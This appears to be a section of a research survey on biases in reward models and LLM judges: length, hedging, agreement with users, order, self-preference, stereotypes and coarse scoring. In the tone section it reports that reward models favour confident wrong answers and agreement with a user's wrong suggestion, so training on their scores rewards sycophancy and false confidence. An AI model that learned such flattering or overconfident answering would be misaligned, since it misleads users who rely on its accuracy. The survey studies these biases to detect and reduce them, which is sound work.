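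Model size doesn't seem to explain this bias. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on the preference data used for version 0.2 of Skywork's reward models. The model scored 87.6, 70.6 and 42.4, almost the same as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model in the table.

*BiasReducer* (2026) builds a similar test from votes on Chatbot Arena. It keeps pairs in which one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but the voter preferred the shorter one. A judge that always chose the shorter response would get a perfect score, so the test can't detect overcorrection. RM-Bench can, because a bias against elaborate responses would lower a judge's score on its easy pairs.

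### Tone, confidence and agreement

Reward models also penalise expressions of uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Training on such scores therefore rewards a policy for sounding confident when it is wrong.

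All five models also favoured answers that agreed with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. Skywork-V2 then preferred the user's wrong answer 31% of the time, and the other models' rates ranged from 24% to 63%. Removing a direction from the models' internal state did not fix this, because it also made them less likely to agree with users who were right.

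Prompted judges also react to tone. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten in cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tones, and found that current judges were no less sensitive to tone than those of 2024. Current judges also rated a better response less favourably when it contained an invented citation. Neither reaction is necessarily wrong. Many people would mark down the angry maths answer that asked the user, "Do I have to spell it out for you?", and it is reasonable to distrust a made-up source.

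### Order

Reward models and prompted language models both avoid order bias when they score one response at a time. A reward model that reads both responses together, like the one Xu and colleagues used for routing, could have this bias.

Researchers measure order bias by swapping the responses and counting changed verdicts, but some verdicts change even without a swap. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one judge changed about 3% of its verdicts when given identical comparisons again at a temperature of 0. Subramanian found raw flip rates of at most about 3% for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, so those rates may reflect little or no order bias.

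After subtracting the changes that occur on repetition, Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the order of the responses changed at most 6 verdicts per 100 for the five judges from 2026, compared with 37 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. Reasoning also makes small judges less sensitive to order. In an experiment by Jayarao and colleagues, 91% of Qwen3-4B's verdicts stayed the same after a swap when it reasoned, compared with 83% when it did not.

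Some fairly recent judges still have a strong order bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in both orders. Of the 908 comparisons in which its verdicts conflicted, it chose whichever summary came second in 794 and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 conflicts and a weaker preference for the second summary. Haiku 4.5 was the most accurate judge in Lail and Markham's experiment, but there it rated each response separately, so order bias could not affect it.

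The way researchers extract a verdict can exaggerate a judge's position bias. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examines a method that saves compute by reading the verdict from the probabilities of the first output token. Three Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On such pairs, the method mostly picked whichever response came first. Across five judges, these forced verdicts flipped 90% of the time when the responses were swapped, compared with 48% when the judge finished writing. The judges' accuracy hardly changed, so the method mainly misleads people auditing a judge.

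Averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders cancels a consistent preference for one place, because each response gets the advantage once.

If only the verdicts are available, swapping the order of the two responses can identify unreliable comparisons but can't show which response is better. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the JudgeBench label on 60% to 69% of pairs with stable verdicts but only 47% to 51% of pairs with verdicts that flipped. A result near 50% is unsurprising for the flipped pairs, because one of the two opposite verdicts must be wrong.

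Reward models have a different kind of order bias, which occurs within a single response, so scoring responses separately does not prevent it. Fein and colleagues varied the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions and found that all five reward models they tested favoured some positions, with differences of 2% to 28%.

### Favouring their own kind

Prompted judges tend to favour their own answers, a bias called self-preference. Counting how often a model chooses its own answer is a poor measure of this bias, because a strong model compared with a much weaker one may be right to choose its own every time (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026).

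*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures how much judges favor their own answers to medical questions by comparing each model's ranking of its own answer with the average ranking from outside judges. If a model ranks its own answer second and outside judges rank it fourth on average, the difference is two places. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, and removing the marking rubric did not weaken it. The outside judges are also language models, so the test cannot prove which ranking is right.

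One proposed explanation for self-preference is that a judge scores text higher when the text is predictable to it, as its own usually is. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable outputs, self-preference was still 1.48 on coding tasks but only 1.03 on health questions, where 1 means no self-preference. Predictability therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, at least for code. The bias was stronger for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own.

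In the medical test, judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family, by about as much as they favoured their own answers. This family bias makes preference leakage plausible, in which a judge favours a policy because the policy learned from data that the judge or a related model wrote or labelled. But the medical test doesn't show how much of a model's style another model picks up by training on its outputs.

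A reward model writes no responses, so it can't prefer its own, but it may prefer the style of its base model. Malik and colleagues, cited by Fein and colleagues, found that reward models rank responses from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average.

Fein and colleagues also measured preferences for particular models' styles. For each of ten language models, they calculated how much more probable a response was under that model than under the others, then compared this with the reward. Some styles raised the reward and others lowered it. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. The strongest were between 0.2 and 0.4, which means a single model's style accounted for roughly 4% to 16% of the variation in reward rankings in those cases. These figures are on a different scale from the rankings in the medical test, so comparing the two can't show which kind of judge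 is more partial.

### Social bias

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models and similar systems on safety, morality, ethics and social stereotypes. ArmoRM, one of the five they studied closely, preferred the safe response in 84.8% of 1,183 safety pairs. It did worst on discrimination (76.4%) and best on information hazards such as privacy breaches (90.5%). An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024 scored 92.2% overall and 85.7% on discrimination.

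The test for stereotypes was StereoSet, which gives a short context and several possible next sentences. For example, after "My professor is a Hispanic man", the reward model scores "He came here illegally" and "He is a legal citizen". The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the stereotype higher, converted from the published log-odds. An unbiased model would be at about 50%.

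| Reward model | RewardBench | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 90.5 | 67 | 61 | 46 | 46 | 54 |
| Skywork, 8B (2024) | 92.8 | 64 | 58 | 43 | 40 | 51 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.0 | 63 | 61 | 44 | 44 | 53 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 87.6 | 52 | 48 | 33 | 33 | 41 |
| Eurus-RM, 7B | 83.2 | 64 | 60 | 50 | 42 | 55 |

ArmoRM's overall figure of 54% combines a clear preference for gender stereotypes, the strongest of the five, with a slight preference against racial ones. The religion column covers only 78 pairs, and ArmoRM's result there could be due to chance.

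A model that avoids stereotypes can end up preferring irrelevant text. Given a choice between a stereotypical but relevant sentence and an irrelevant one, ArmoRM chose the stereotypical sentence about 87% of the time. InternLM2, which avoided stereotypes most, chose the irrelevant sentence 56% of the time, but it also preferred the relevant sentence when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation.

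On another test, WinoGender, ArmoRM's gender bias varied with the prompt. The test changes only the pronoun in sentences about people at work, such as "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash". ArmoRM preferred the female version 51% of the time, which suggests almost no bias, but only 41% of the time when the prompt told the model to complete the sentence. The 2024 Skywork model preferred the female version 73% of the time.

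ArmoRM's WinoGender result is also fragile because its scores for the two versions differed by only about 0.002 on average across occupations. Processing the same text in batches of a different size changed between 2% and 20% of the models' WinoGender choices, and ArmoRM was among the most affected. A score close to 50% may therefore partly reflect rounding noise. The StereoSet result for gender is more reliable because its direction stayed the same when the prompt changed.

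A high RewardBench score is little help in finding a reward model without gender bias. Across the 24 models with RewardBench scores, the correlation between score and gender bias on WinoGender was −0.09. The correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes on StereoSet was −0.37, which could be due to chance. Higher-scoring models avoided racial stereotypes more often (correlation 0.56), but this mostly reflected differences between families of base models.

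In the closest test of prompted judges, Jayarao and colleagues told Qwen3-4B that one assistant belonged to a particular group, defined for example by gender or race. The model kept its verdict 87.8% of the time without reasoning and 93.2% with reasoning. Adding an irrelevant note, such as one about volunteering at an animal shelter, gave almost the same results (89.2% and 93.8%), so most of the changes seem to come from adding a note, regardless of its content.

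These results don't show that prompted judges are less biased than ArmoRM. An announced identity is an artificial cue, and a judge could ignore it but still prefer a response that describes nurses as women. For a direct comparison, prompted judges would need to choose between the same StereoSet and WinoGender sentences.

### Scores that are too coarse or too fine

A plain prompted judge can give the same score to responses of very different quality, while a reward model can give different scores to responses that are equally good. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* shows these biases in its translation and "dense" examples.

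| Responses compared | Plain prompted judge | Skywork-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct translation, garbled translation | 100, 100 | 25.5, 0.0 |
| Two good sentences using "dense" | 100, 100 | 33.1, 8.0 |
| Coherent explanation, garbled explanation | 100, 0 | 77.2, 0.0 |

Skywork-27B scored the two good sentences 25.1 points apart, almost exactly the gap it put between the good and garbled translations. The prompted judge missed the garbled translation but detected the garbled explanation, so it can detect at least some nonsense.

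Prompted judges tend to reuse a few ratings, while the Bradley-Terry loss rewards a model for separating the scores of the two responses in every labelled pair, even when the annotator only slightly preferred one.

Neither problem affects every judge of its kind. RewardBench 2's Ties domain penalises judges that score valid answers too far apart. Among prompted judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 in this domain and Claude Opus 4 scored 83.7. Among reward models, the Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-V2 scored 72.9 and a 70-billion-parameter model from Malik and colleagues scored 88.3.

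### Inherited bias

A reward model trained on a prompted judge's ratings can inherit that judge's biases. Random errors in the ratings average out during training, but a consistent preference, such as an extra half point for long answers, does not. More ratings from the same judge would only make the reward model learn this preference more precisely.

Many reward models are exposed to this risk, including ArmoRM, whose largest source of ratings was GPT-4. INF-ORM's training weighted each preference pair by GPT-4o's estimate of how much better the chosen response was. Malik and colleagues trained some of their reward models on about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o.

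When both kinds of judge share a bias, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs and are right on 94% of those. If instead a shared bias makes both wrong on 10% of pairs, while their other errors are independent and each is still right on 80% of pairs overall, they agree on 82% of pairs but are right on only 86% of those.

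The size of this effect in ArmoRM is unknown, but decision models offer a partial comparison because most of them, like reward models, are fine-tuned language models that generate no text. Lukassen and colleagues found that decision models and current prompted judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. Some of this correlation may come from the test items, because a badly rewritten answer could mislead any judge.

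Fine-tuning can also introduce a bias or strengthen an existing one. Adding a note that claimed most people preferred the worse response changed 6 more of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts per 100 than repeating the comparison did. For two decision models built from Qwen3.8-27B, the differences were 26 and 27. A reward model's biases can therefore come from its training as well as from the judge that labelled its data.

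Researchers could use ArmoRM for a fairly easy test of whether reward models inherit biases from the raters behind their training data. They could pad responses or change their tone, then see whether ArmoRM's two helpfulness ratings, one learned from people and one from GPT-4, change differently. The two ratings share a backbone and come from different datasets, so the test would not completely isolate GPT-4's influence. A cleaner experiment would have people and GPT-4 rate the same responses, then train two otherwise identical reward models, one on each set of ratings.
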